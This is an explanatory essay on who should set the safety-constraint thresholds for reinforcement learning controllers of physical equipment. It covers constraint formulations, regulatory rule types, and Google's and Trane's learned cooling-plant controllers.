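# Who should set the constraint thresholds for deployed reinforcement learning controllers

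## Reinforcement learning controllers and their constraint thresholds

A reinforcement learning controller is software that controls physical equipment, such as the chillers of a data centre or the pumps of a waterworks, and that learned by trial and error which commands to send. Engineers chose a score, such as energy saved, and ran a training procedure that searched for behaviour with a high score. A high score is seldom enough, because a controller trained only to save energy could let the building get hot. The people who build these controllers therefore add numerical limits, such as a maximum temperature or a permitted number of hours above it. A constraint threshold is the limit, as set in the controller's training or operation, that a measured cost or physical quantity must not exceed.

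Someone has to choose that number, perhaps a regulator, the plant's operator, or the developer who builds and trains the controller. They also have to choose the form of the limit, because a limit of "ten hours" can take several forms that permit quite different behaviour. The threshold in the software is the last in a series of numbers, which starts with how much harm people will tolerate.

### How a learned controller works

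The state of a reinforcement learning controller is what it can read at a given moment, such as temperatures, flows, the weather and the time of day. An action is a command it can send, such as a fan speed or a valve position. The reward is a number it receives after each action that measures how well things went, such as the negative of the electricity used in the past hour. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and the purpose of training is to find a good one.

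Training is a loop in which the controller reads the state and sends an action, the plant (or more often a simulator of it) responds, and the controller receives a reward. The loop then repeats from the new state. One complete run, perhaps a thousand steps long, is an episode. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. Because training favors a high total rather than a high reward at each step, a controller can learn to use electricity to cool a building at night if that saves more at noon.

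The finished policy is usually a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights, and no single weight is the temperature limit. An inspector cannot read the limit off the network as they would read the setting off a thermostat, so they have to look at how the developer specified the task.

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that the risks of reinforcement learning begin with the system's specification, before it has produced any output. Choosing a reward, they write, "often amounts to a decision of public policy", and the engineers who make the choice need help with both goals and constraints.

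### How a limit enters the training

The simplest way to discourage hot hours is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. The designer then has to guess the right penalty. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, object that this leaves one person to balance performance against safety by hand. Researchers mostly prefer the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps reward and safety apart. Every step yields a reward and also a cost, a number that counts what ought not to happen. Write R for the total reward over an episode, C for the total cost and d for the ceiling on cost. The task is then:

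maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Many versions give later steps less weight, and a plant can have several costs, each with its own ceiling. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives system temperatures, contact forces and minimum battery levels as typical physical constraints.

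This scheme has two numbers to set. In the running tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robots, they are a speed limit and a ceiling, d. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the episode's total, and the average total must not exceed d, which is usually 25. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot can break the speed limit in 25 steps of a full-length episode, on average, and still count as safe. If a regulator fixed the speed limit and left d to the developer, the developer would decide how often the robot may exceed the limit.

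A common training method turns the ceiling back into a penalty and lets the algorithm find its size. It maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is the penalty per unit of cost, which rises while average cost is above d and falls while it is below. Whoever sets d has in effect decided how much electricity it is worth using to avoid an hour of overheating, without having to state the figure.

### Three forms of limit

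The ceiling on expected cost is only one way to write a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations in common use, three of which matter most for equipment.

A limit on expected cumulative cost keeps the average total at or below the threshold d. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted form. A limit on the probability of an exceedance caps the chance that the measured quantity passes its limit at least once in an episode. A limit on every step requires the quantity to stay within bounds at each moment, with certainty.

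For example, a cooling controller might run for 1,000 hours, where each hour above the temperature limit adds 1 to the cost and the threshold d is 10. Policy A always produces ten hot hours, scattered over the period. Policy B produces no hot hours in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% the cooling fails at the start and all 1,000 hours are hot. Both policies have an expected cost of 10, since policy B's is 0.01 × 1,000. The table adds an illustrative 5% cap on the chance of any hot hour and two other forms of constraint.

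| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hot hours at most 10 | 10, passes | 10, passes |
| Chance of any hot hour at most 5% | 100%, fails | 1%, passes |
| No hot hour at any step | fails | fails |
| At most 10 hot hours in every possible run | 10, passes | up to 1,000, fails |
| Average over the worst 10% of runs at most 10 | 10, passes | 100, fails |

The expected-cost limit cannot separate the two policies. The probability limit rejects policy A, which has ten brief warm spells, and accepts policy B, which may overheat the building for six weeks. The every-step limit rejects both. Most plant managers would presumably want to accept A and reject B, but none of the three main forms gives that result. A ceiling on the total in every run, another of the seven forms in the survey, would do so, as would a limit on the average of the worst runs. Policy B's worst tenth of runs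 consists of the 1% with 1,000 hot hours and another 9% with none, so its average is 100 hot hours, ten times the ceiling. The difference between the policies would also be hard to detect by statistical testing, because an inspector who watched 100 runs of policy B would have a 37% chance of seeing no hot hours.

Researchers have made this complaint for some time. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a training method aimed at rare bad outcomes, objects that an expected-cost limit lets a policy offset catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst runs are. They tested policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running each policy for 100 episodes with a cost limit of d = 25, and averaged the ten highest-cost episodes. These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.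 One algorithm had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Only that case fits the paper's title, since the other eight of their nine results also broke the average limit. The experiment is therefore evidence that an average can hide a bad tail, and that an algorithm trained with a ceiling may exceed it even on average. A stricter form of constraint is not always workable. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on a navigation task crowded with hazards, the robots almost stopped doing the task before the worst episodes came within the ceiling. On running tasks, however, several methods controlled the tail and kept the score high.

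A threshold that makes sense in one constraint formulation can be meaningless in another. Wachi and colleagues relate the formulations using the fact that the chance of at least one exceedance is never larger than the expected number of exceedances. By this inequality, an expected-cost limit of d = 0.01 guarantees at most a 1% chance of any hot hour. A limit of d = 10 gives no guarantee about that chance.

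Zero is the only value at which the three main forms agree. Costs cannot be negative, so a policy with an expected cost of zero never exceeds the limit, except in events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for that target on the ground that a positive threshold "explicitly permits a certain level of unsafety". That is true, but not every plant can meet a limit of zero. Tomilin and colleagues contrast nuclear reactor control, where they see no room for error, with self-driving cars among unpredictable pedestrians, where perfect safety is sometimes impossible. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) takes a middle course for one-off decisions such as drug doses, requiring the actual cost of each decision, not just its average, to stay within the limit with a stated probability. In the cooling plant, a tolerance of 1% for each hour taken separately would allow policy B, and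 also policy A if its ten hot hours fall at random.

Developers can also convert one form of constraint into another while the controller is running. A run-time monitor is a simpler, separate program or device that watches a learned controller and overrides it when it is about to pass a limit. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) sets the monitor's limit for each step by dividing the unused part of the total by the number of steps left. For the cooling plant, the limit in the first hour would be 10/1,000, or 0.01. A hot hour costs 1, so the monitor would forbid every hot hour until ten hours remained, and then permit all ten in a row. Tomashevskiy designed the method for costs that vary by degree, such as closeness to other cars, and adds a factor that tightens the limit in dense traffic, so this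 example does not refute it. But an operator who asked for "at most ten hours" would get behaviour that depended on a formula the developer picked.

### One number across different tasks

A regulator that had settled on the form of a constraint might then want the same ceiling for every machine. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested a shared ceiling on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In their main experiments, each task had its own ceiling, between 5 and 40. For comparison, they repeated the training with a ceiling of 20 for every task. The figures below are for their reference controller, which was trained using the true costs. "Return" is the total reward, and its scale differs from task to task.

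| Task | Own ceiling | Return | Cost | Return with ceiling 20 | Cost with ceiling 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 4.82 | 2,803 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 4.88 | 3,075 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5.03 | 6,248 | 19.68 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 20.70 | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 1.81 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 2.62 | 18.50 |

On Push and Button, where a robot has to reach targets without hitting obstacles, the uniform ceiling was too tight, and returns fell by 62% and 71%. Li and colleagues say they fell to near zero, which slightly overstates the drop for this controller, though the return of their own method fell from 8.73 to 1.78 on Button. On the three running tasks, the same ceiling was too loose. The robots used up the extra allowance, committing about four times as many violations as before, and their returns rose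 by between 0.6% and 7%.

*CRAX* supports the same conclusion. On two of its eight tasks, at the easiest level, a ceiling of 25 made no difference, because even a controller that ignored costs stayed below it. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the ceiling from 25 to 15, the score fell much more than it rose when they raised the ceiling to 35. Setting the ceiling too low therefore reduces performance more than setting it too high by the same amount increases it, which gives an operator a constant reason to ask for a higher ceiling.

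All of these robots are simulated, so the size of the drop on Push doesn't tell us what would happen in a refinery. The modest finding that does carry over is that the same d can have no effect on one machine and severely impair another, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. Li and colleagues' remedy was to scale their ceilings to the difficulty of each task, which is normal in research because it keeps comparisons between algorithms informative. As public policy, however, this would allow the most violations on the machines that are hardest to run safely. A limit meant to protect people has to be based first on the harm that violations would cause.

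### From tolerable harm to constraint threshold

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards. Some risks are unacceptable and some are broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if the firm has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to the consultancy Risktec, the highest tolerable yearly risk of death in hazardous industries is usually 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the broadly acceptable level for both is 1 in a million.

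No sensor can measure a yearly risk of death, so someone has to translate it, in stages, into a quantity that instruments can measure. The legal limit is a number that a law, regulator or licence makes binding, such as a temperature, a concentration or a count of exceedances per year. If the law fixes only the result and leaves the means to the firm, it is a performance standard. The operating limit is the number the operator works to, and it is normally stricter than the legal limit. The constraint threshold is the last number, set inside the controller. The gap between each number and the next is a margin that allows for measurement error, delay and prediction error.

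In an invented example, the law forbids temperatures above 30 °C in a chemical store, and the operator's own limit is 27 °C. The developer trains the controller with a cost of 1 for each hour above 26 °C and a threshold of d = 10 over 1,000 hours. Ten hours above 26 °C are then harmless. If the developer had instead counted hours above 30 °C, the same threshold would have allowed ten hours of illegal temperatures.

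Setting the margins also involves choices. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's method, the average cost must stay below the limit by a margin that depends on how noisy the outcome is and what chance of exceeding the limit one will accept. At full dose, the margin is about 3.0 times their measure of the noise for a 1% chance and about 3.7 times for a 0.1% chance. An engineer can estimate the noise, but deciding what chance to accept is a judgement about other people's safety, and it can easily end up as a line in a configuration file.

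Regulators decide how much harm is tolerable and set legal limits. They have public authority but know less about any particular machine, and they often take figures from standards bodies, where engineers, mostly from industry, agree on technical rules. Operators set operating limits. They know their own equipment, but stricter limits cost them money. Developers usually set the constraint threshold because they write the code, and they know best how far a trained policy tends to overshoot.

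Sometimes the developer sets the constraint threshold because nobody else has. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that in many cases people assume the safety constraints without the system's operator or product manager specifying them. They also describe training a policy for a range of thresholds at once, so that the user can see how much each would reduce performance and then choose. Gilbert and colleagues note that human operators defined the safety constraints for Google's data-centre cooling. Li and colleagues instead infer the threshold from people's judgements about which of two runs is better and whether each is safe. The people who label the runs would then be setting the threshold, whether or not anyone had appointed them to do so.

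Responsibility for setting constraint thresholds is divided differently among regulators, standards bodies, operators and developers in cooling plants, waterworks, diesel engines, nuclear reactors, power grids and traffic signals, and under the European Union's AI Act. Each case raises the questions of who set which threshold and how anyone else could check whether the equipment kept to it.

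## Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

A government that wants a chemical plant to cause less harm can order it to install a particular device, forbid it to exceed a numerical limit, or require its managers to study the plant's risks and act on what they find. Scholars usually call these prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules. The type of rule largely determines who sets the limits. The regulator sets them in a performance-based rule, while firms choose their own under a management-based rule. A prescriptive rule may include no numerical limit on the result.

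### Four types of rule

The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that people use the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently. For example, the federal pipeline regulator, which sponsored the study, called its rules on risk-management programmes "performance-based". The rules required managers to take certain steps but not to achieve any particular level of safety, which is closer to what most people mean by "prescriptive".

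The committee replaced the labels with two distinctions, set out in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same report. A rule can require a means (an action, such as fitting a certain valve) or an end (an outcome to reach or avoid). It can also target one contributor to the harm (the micro level) or the harm as a whole (the macro level). Together these distinctions give four types of rule, and US pipeline law includes all four.

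| Type | Common label | Example from pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Operators must protect steel pipe from corrosion, generally with a low-voltage current |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Pressure must stay below a maximum, which an official formula gives for each pipeline |
| Macro-means | Management-based | Operators must analyse the risks of their own pipelines and run a programme to control them |
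| Macro-ends | General duty or liability | Operators face penalties and damages claims after a spill |

Each rule suits the problem it addresses. Engineers understand corrosion well and one remedy works almost everywhere, so the regulator requires it. Whether a pipe bursts depends on the steel, wall thickness and fabrication method. A designer can trade these off, so the regulator limits the pressure but doesn't prescribe the design. The danger from diggers and ploughs depends on where the pipe runs, which the operator knows better than a federal official. Liability applies only after the harm, but the prospect of paying can make a firm careful beforehand.

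### Where a constraint threshold fits

The pressure limit is the rule most similar to a constraint threshold. Both restrict one measured quantity at one point on the path to harm, and both leave open how to stay within the limit. The pipeline designer may choose thicker steel, and the learned controller may follow any policy that keeps the cost within the threshold. The committee uses "regulation" only for legally binding commands, so a threshold that a developer sets in a training script is not a regulation in that sense. But it has the form of a micro-ends rule, with the controller in place of the firm.

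A regulator who wanted to make the threshold binding would have to word the rule carefully. A rule that a chemical store may spend at most ten hours in every 1,000 above 30 °C sets the required result. Requiring the developer to train the controller with a threshold of d = 10 would only prescribe a method, because training with a ceiling does not ensure that the finished controller keeps to it, as Tetteh and Fleming's tests showed. An inspector who found the right value of d in the developer's files would therefore learn very little about the temperature in the store.

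Some rules specify both a means and an end. The Transportation Research Board gives the example of requiring relief valves that open at a stated pressure. A rule requiring a run-time monitor that overrides the controller at 29 °C would have the same structure, and an inspector could test the monitor without knowing anything about the controller's neural network.

A strict performance standard can leave little freedom in how to meet it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its nitrogen oxide limits for engines by nearly 90% in 2007, manufacturers could formally still choose how to comply, but most had to fit catalytic converters because no other available technology would meet the limits. Tetteh and Fleming's nearly idle robots were similarly constrained. A regulator who sets a very low threshold may in effect also be choosing the controller's policy, which may be to do nothing.

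Performance standards also differ in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) compares two possible rules for vegetation beside a railway. One requires that it not become a fire hazard, and the other that it stay at least three feet from the track. The first gives both the railway and the inspector more room for judgement. A training algorithm needs a numerical threshold, so when the legal standard is vague, the developer who writes the cost function tends to set it.

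### When performance standards work

The article by Coglianese and Nash summarises a 2002 workshop for officials from a dozen government agencies and researchers from several fields. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so the article records informed opinion without testing it. The discussion suggests that a good performance standard requires a regulator that can measure the result, knows what level to demand, and can monitor firms at a bearable cost.

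A sensor can easily measure what comes out of a smokestack, but the risk of rare disasters such as reactor meltdowns is much harder to measure, so regulators have to rely on predictions from computer models. One participant warned that firms might fall into "legitimate self-delusion", interpreting their own models to favor their plans. Learned controllers involve both easy and hard measurements. Anyone with a thermometer can count the hours a building spends above 26 °C. But if the cooling fails completely in one run out of a hundred, the estimate of that risk will probably come from a simulator, perhaps the one in which the developer trained the controller.

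To set a limit, a regulator needs to know how the measured quantity relates to the harm, such as how much illness a given concentration of a pollutant causes. Workshop participants noted that this relationship is sometimes poorly understood. A badly chosen limit may do little damage while cautious people run the plant, because they stay well inside it. A learned controller does not keep that margin unless someone trains it to, and may use most of what the limit allows, as Li and colleagues' running robots did. Replacing human operators with a learned controller could therefore expose a mistake in a legal limit that had been harmless for years.

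The Transportation Research Board advises regulators to ask who collects the monitoring data, how to verify them, and whether the firm or the regulator must prove that the result met the standard. Firms that report on themselves sometimes distort or invent their figures. One remedy is to monitor quantities that the rule does not mention, since manipulating one number may leave traces in others.

Even an honest firm can comply with a performance standard in a way that defeats its purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls one version of this "teaching to the test". Diesel engine makers did it fraudulently, with engines that passed the emissions test but polluted on the road. Another pitfall is tunnel vision, where a standard protects one value at the expense of others. When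 US regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The early standard for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that met it endangered children and smaller adults.

Tunnel vision is a particular hazard for reinforcement learning, because training does not account for any quantity left out of the reward and the constraints. A cooling controller with a limit on temperature but none on humidity could save electricity by letting the air grow damp until equipment corroded. A human operator would probably notice the damp and act. A humidity limit solves that problem once someone has thought to add one, much as US regulators eventually wrote a test of whether adults could open containers.

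These conditions are plausible, but researchers have barely tested them. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other types of rules. They asked the workshop participants, searched the academic literature and wrote to an international mailing list on regulation, but found none. Fifteen years later, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* still said that claims about the merits of each type were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. Coglianese also sat on the Academies' committee, so the two findings are not fully independent. The evidence does not support a general claim that performance standards work better or worse than the alternatives.

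### The case for management-based rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that the choice of rule depends on two conditions. If the government can easily measure the result, a performance standard is workable. If the regulated firms are alike and their technology changes little over time, the regulator can find one good method and prescribe it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

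Meat processing is an example of management-based regulation. Inspectors in the US used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes, and new production methods made their job harder. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each firm has to identify the stages of production at which it can control a hazard and set a critical limit for each stage. It also has to decide how often to check each limit, say what it will do if a stage goes outside its limit, and keep records. Firms do not need approval for their plans in advance, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples. A firm that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if it followed its plan.

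The firms in this system set their own thresholds, and the government keeps control of the final result. An operator who set a learned controller's constraint thresholds within a legal limit would be in much the same position.

For AI in general, Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that regulators should rely mainly on management-based rules. By "guardrails" they mean fixed rules, both prescriptive and performance-based. To write such rules, regulators generalise about things that are similar and stay the same for a while. AI systems differ in purpose, internal design and training data, and firms keep changing them. Regulators also know less about the systems than developers do, and may be unable to define or observe the outputs that matter. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to address. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may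 still learn to discriminate from postcodes.

Coglianese and Crum would instead require firms to describe what each system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it, document the results and repeat the process as things change. Regulators or outside auditors would inspect this work. Coglianese and Crum call such rules "leashes" because a person must keep overseeing the system.

Coglianese and Crum's example closest to physical equipment is a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was, and the safety driver was not paying attention. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. That may be right, but the case supports a performance standard at least as well. A regulator could have required test cars to stop for a pedestrian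 crossing a dark road, without knowing how the software classified objects.

Coglianese and Crum accept in a footnote that performance tests can still suit AI tools built for "narrow, well-defined tasks" or embedded in a larger technological system. They say an AI-assisted brake could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other brake. Most learned controllers fit that description. A cooling plant controller, for example, has one job in one plant, and engineers can measure its effects with instruments they were using long before neural networks ran such plants. A performance standard is also workable by Coglianese and Lazer's first question wherever the harm follows closely from a quantity that sensors can measure.

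The footnote does not settle the matter for every threshold. Cars have to stop on similar roads, but waterworks and refineries differ a good deal, so one shared constraint threshold would probably suit them no better than it suited Li and colleagues' robots. A regulator can reasonably set one legal limit on the concentration of a poison in drinking water, because the people who drink it are much the same everywhere. But each waterworks may need its own operating limit and its own value of d, because those numbers depend on how fast the plant responds, how good its sensors are and how far its controller tends to overshoot.

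Performance limits are also harder to apply to rare disasters. Testers can repeat a braking test as often as they like, but explosions at a single refinery are too rare to show whether its controller is safe. This strengthens the case for management-based rules, since the regulator can at least require the firm to look for ways the controller could fail. Coglianese and Crum say that such rules can be combined with targeted limits. For learned controllers, the sensible combination seems to be a legal limit on the measured result and a duty on the firm to justify the stricter thresholds it uses to stay within that limit.

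The evidence for management-based rules is a little better than for performance standards, though still thin. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that linked planning laws in some US states to lower toxic air pollution, and linked food safety plans to fewer illnesses. The Transportation Research Board adds that the benefits may fade as planning turns into paperwork. Some people in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping", meaning thorough records that have little to do with what happens on the platform.

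Management-based rules are also hard to enforce. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, which was manageable when inspections followed checklists. Judging a firm's management programme takes more expertise. The agency struggled to hire and train people who could do it, so it required operators to hire independent auditors, but then it had to find people who could evaluate those auditors.

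### Regulators, operators and developers

The strongest reason to let regulators set limits is that people outside the firms involved bear the harm. Someone who lives next to a refinery has no contract with its operator or with the firm that trained its controller, but can vote for the government that appoints the regulator. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They are writing about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but the argument is not specific to those systems. They also say that a threshold fixed in advance may prevent motivated reasoning. A firm that has already paid for a system will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

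Koessler and colleagues, however, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One of their examples comes from US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That threshold does not specify the pressure in a hydraulic line. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set limits on things that are easier to evaluate. Legitimacy is thus a good reason for regulators to decide how much harm is tolerable, but a weaker reason for them to choose the value of d in a particular controller.

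The usual objection to regulators setting thresholds is that they know too little about each plant to choose one number for all plants, and that changing a number may take years of formal procedure. Regulators can partly address this by setting different limits for different classes of plant. They can also fix a formula, as with pipeline pressure, and let each operator put in its own figures, though someone still has to check those figures.

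Operators know things that regulators don't, such as which sensor reads high in the afternoon and how long a valve takes to close, and they are present when conditions change. Coglianese and Lazer add that people are more likely to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable, and so may comply with them more readily.

Operators usually gain from loose limits, as the *CRAX* results suggest. This is a bigger problem when an exceedance harms other people. A company whose own servers overheat pays for the damage, so it has good reason to choose a sensible temperature limit, while a company whose chimney pollutes a town does not pay in the same way unless the law makes it. Liability helps, but insurance and bankruptcy can shield a firm from the full cost, and managers may expect to leave before anything goes wrong.

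Some operators also lack the expertise that the argument assumes. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management-based rules to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that their engineering departments could not cope, and preferred to be told exactly what to do. A small waterworks that bought a learned controller might feel the same, and would probably leave the threshold at the value the developer supplied.

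Developers know things about the controller that neither an operator nor a regulator can easily find out. They have seen how far trained policies overshoot their constraint thresholds, which situations the simulator left out, and whether policies that satisfy a constraint on the average still produce a few terrible runs. A developer with many customers may also have seen failures that no single operator has encountered. This makes developers the natural choice to set the margin between the operating limit and the constraint threshold, since that margin has to allow for the controller's errors.

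Developers are less suited to decide what the margin protects. A developer may never have visited the site, and may not know about the school beyond the fence or the unreliable backup pump. Developers also sell performance, so they have their own reason to prefer loose thresholds. The EU's AI Act nevertheless has developers define the metrics and thresholds for testing high-risk systems. Coglianese and Nash ask who controls "the estimation, choice of data, and safety margins" in a performance-based system. If the developer controls all three and also reports the results, the regulator's limit may have little effect on what the controller does.

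### Licensed private regulators and Reward Reports

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes government-licensed private regulators as another candidate. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm of their choice. These firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's goals, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. For refineries, the state might set the tolerable yearly risk of death, and a licensed regulator with its own process engineers would turn that risk into limits for each plant.

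This would bring plant knowledge and public goals together, which none of the other candidates does alone. But a company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one, and the government can stop this only if it can tell which regulators are lenient. It would have to measure results, as it would under a performance standard. If exceedances were frequent, the government would notice a lax regulator fairly soon. If the danger were an explosion once in a thousand years, a lax regulator could keep its licence and its customers for a very long time.

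Gilbert and colleagues propose a Reward Report, which explains what a reinforcement learning system is meant to optimise, why its designers chose that reward and those constraints, and how they will evaluate the system in use. This record would be useful whoever set the limits. The designers revise it when the system or its surroundings change, since a controller that was safe when installed may not stay safe after retraining or after the plant gets a new boiler.

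For the chemical store, a Reward Report could record the legal limit, the operator's limit and the developer's threshold, along with who approved each one and why. A legal duty to keep such a report would be a management-based rule, and firms could fill in the report as carelessly as any other safety plan. At best, an inspector could use it to find out whom to ask about each limit, but would still need the temperature readings to check whether the store had stayed within the limits.

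## Cooling plants, where the building operator sets the limits

The operator of a large building normally decides how warm its air and cooling water may get, and the developer of a learned controller for the cooling plant has to work within those limits. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tried this arrangement in Google's own data centres, and later at two sites that other organisations ran. The operators set the limits, but the developers' choices determined how closely the equipment could approach them.

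### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who applied them by hand. The staff found this laborious and asked whether the system could save as much energy without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted action to the plant.

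The data centre's operators wrote a list of safety constraints, and the software checks each action against it. The control system on site then checks the action again against its own constraints, so a fault in the remote software alone cannot get a forbidden command to the equipment. The software also drops any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. Operators can return the plant to its old rules at any time.

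Google and DeepMind started with a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao's account is a company announcement and gives no figures for the limits or for any breaches of them, so it is better evidence of how Google divided the work than of how well the limits held.

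Google's position was also unusually simple. It owned the servers, employed the operators and had its own laboratory build the controller, so it would bear the consequences of limits that were too loose or too strict.

### Two sites with other managers

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied a similar algorithm to buildings that Google did not run. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The two sites were a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

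At both sites, chillers make cold water, which pumps send round the buildings to cool the air. Cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules about when to start each machine and what temperature to aim for. During a three-month trial at each site, the learned controller and the old one ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

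The trials are good evidence by the standards of the field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) found that 18 of 28 control studies relied on simulation alone and only 5 reached physical hardware or a working facility. Engineers had also tuned the old controller before the trials, so the baseline was not weak. The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, probably because machines running near full capacity leave little to optimise.

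### How the controller picks an action

The plants had two kinds of limit. An action limit applies to a command, such as the temperature a chiller should aim for, and the software can always obey it. A sensor limit applies to what happens next, such as the temperature of the water in the main supply pipe, so the software has to predict whether an action will break it. Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

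1. It read 50 measurements, including temperatures, flows and which machines were on.
2. It generated combinations of 12 settings, such as chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. It discarded those that broke an action limit and kept at most 100,000.
3. For each remaining combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of the limited sensors would reach in that time.
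4. It discarded the combinations that it predicted would break a sensor limit, with an allowance for uncertainty.
5. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn more, again only from those that had passed step 4.

The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. When their predictions differed widely, the controller treated the outcome as uncertain. The developers retrained the networks every day on newly collected data, so the controller kept changing slightly after a manager had approved it.

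The reward was the negative of the energy used and did not include the limits. The networks predicted a temperature, and the software then compared it with the limit. A manager could therefore lower a limit from 45°F to 44°F at noon, and the next decision would use the new limit without retraining. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties for exceeding the limits instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be.

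### Getting limits from facility managers

The controllers had to stay within 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Luo and colleagues drew up the list with Trane and the facility managers, who had never before needed to state their limits formally. A manager could say whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but could not list every problem in advance.

The old controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings constant for long periods, so most of the bad combinations never came up and it did not need a complete list. A controller that searches 100,000 combinations every five minutes is much more likely to find a bad one that the managers forgot to forbid.

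Some limits were also complicated. One kept a temperature below a ceiling calculated from six quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers. The ceiling was 3 degrees above a sloping line between two set values, up to a fixed maximum. In an invented example, it might be 50°F when the outdoor temperature is 75°F and 47°F when it is 90°F. A programmer needs the formula for such a limit, even though an experienced manager may apply something like it by instinct.

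Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. For example, one limit might require two pumps whenever two chillers are running, while another caps the water flow below what two pumps deliver. The controller could satisfy both by switching off a chiller, unless a third limit forbids that so soon after the chiller started. In such cases the plant went back to the old controller while the researchers looked for the conflict.

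Other limits did not contradict each other but were too tight. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found that the old controller had taken actions that the new one was not allowed to take. Some sensor limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers worked with Trane to relax these limits, consulting the facility managers about which ones were necessary.

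The old controller's record is reasonable evidence about comfort, since people in the building would presumably have complained if they had been too hot. But it would be a poor reason to relax a legal limit or one that guards against a rare accident.

All of these methods find limits that are too tight. A missing limit does not stop the controller or make it look worse than the old one, and may even show up as extra energy savings. The people looking for limits to relax were also trying to demonstrate savings. Nothing in the paper suggests that they relaxed a limit improperly, but an operator in the same position should also look for missing limits. One way would be for the facility manager, who can recognise a problem on sight, to review the controller's most unusual actions each week.

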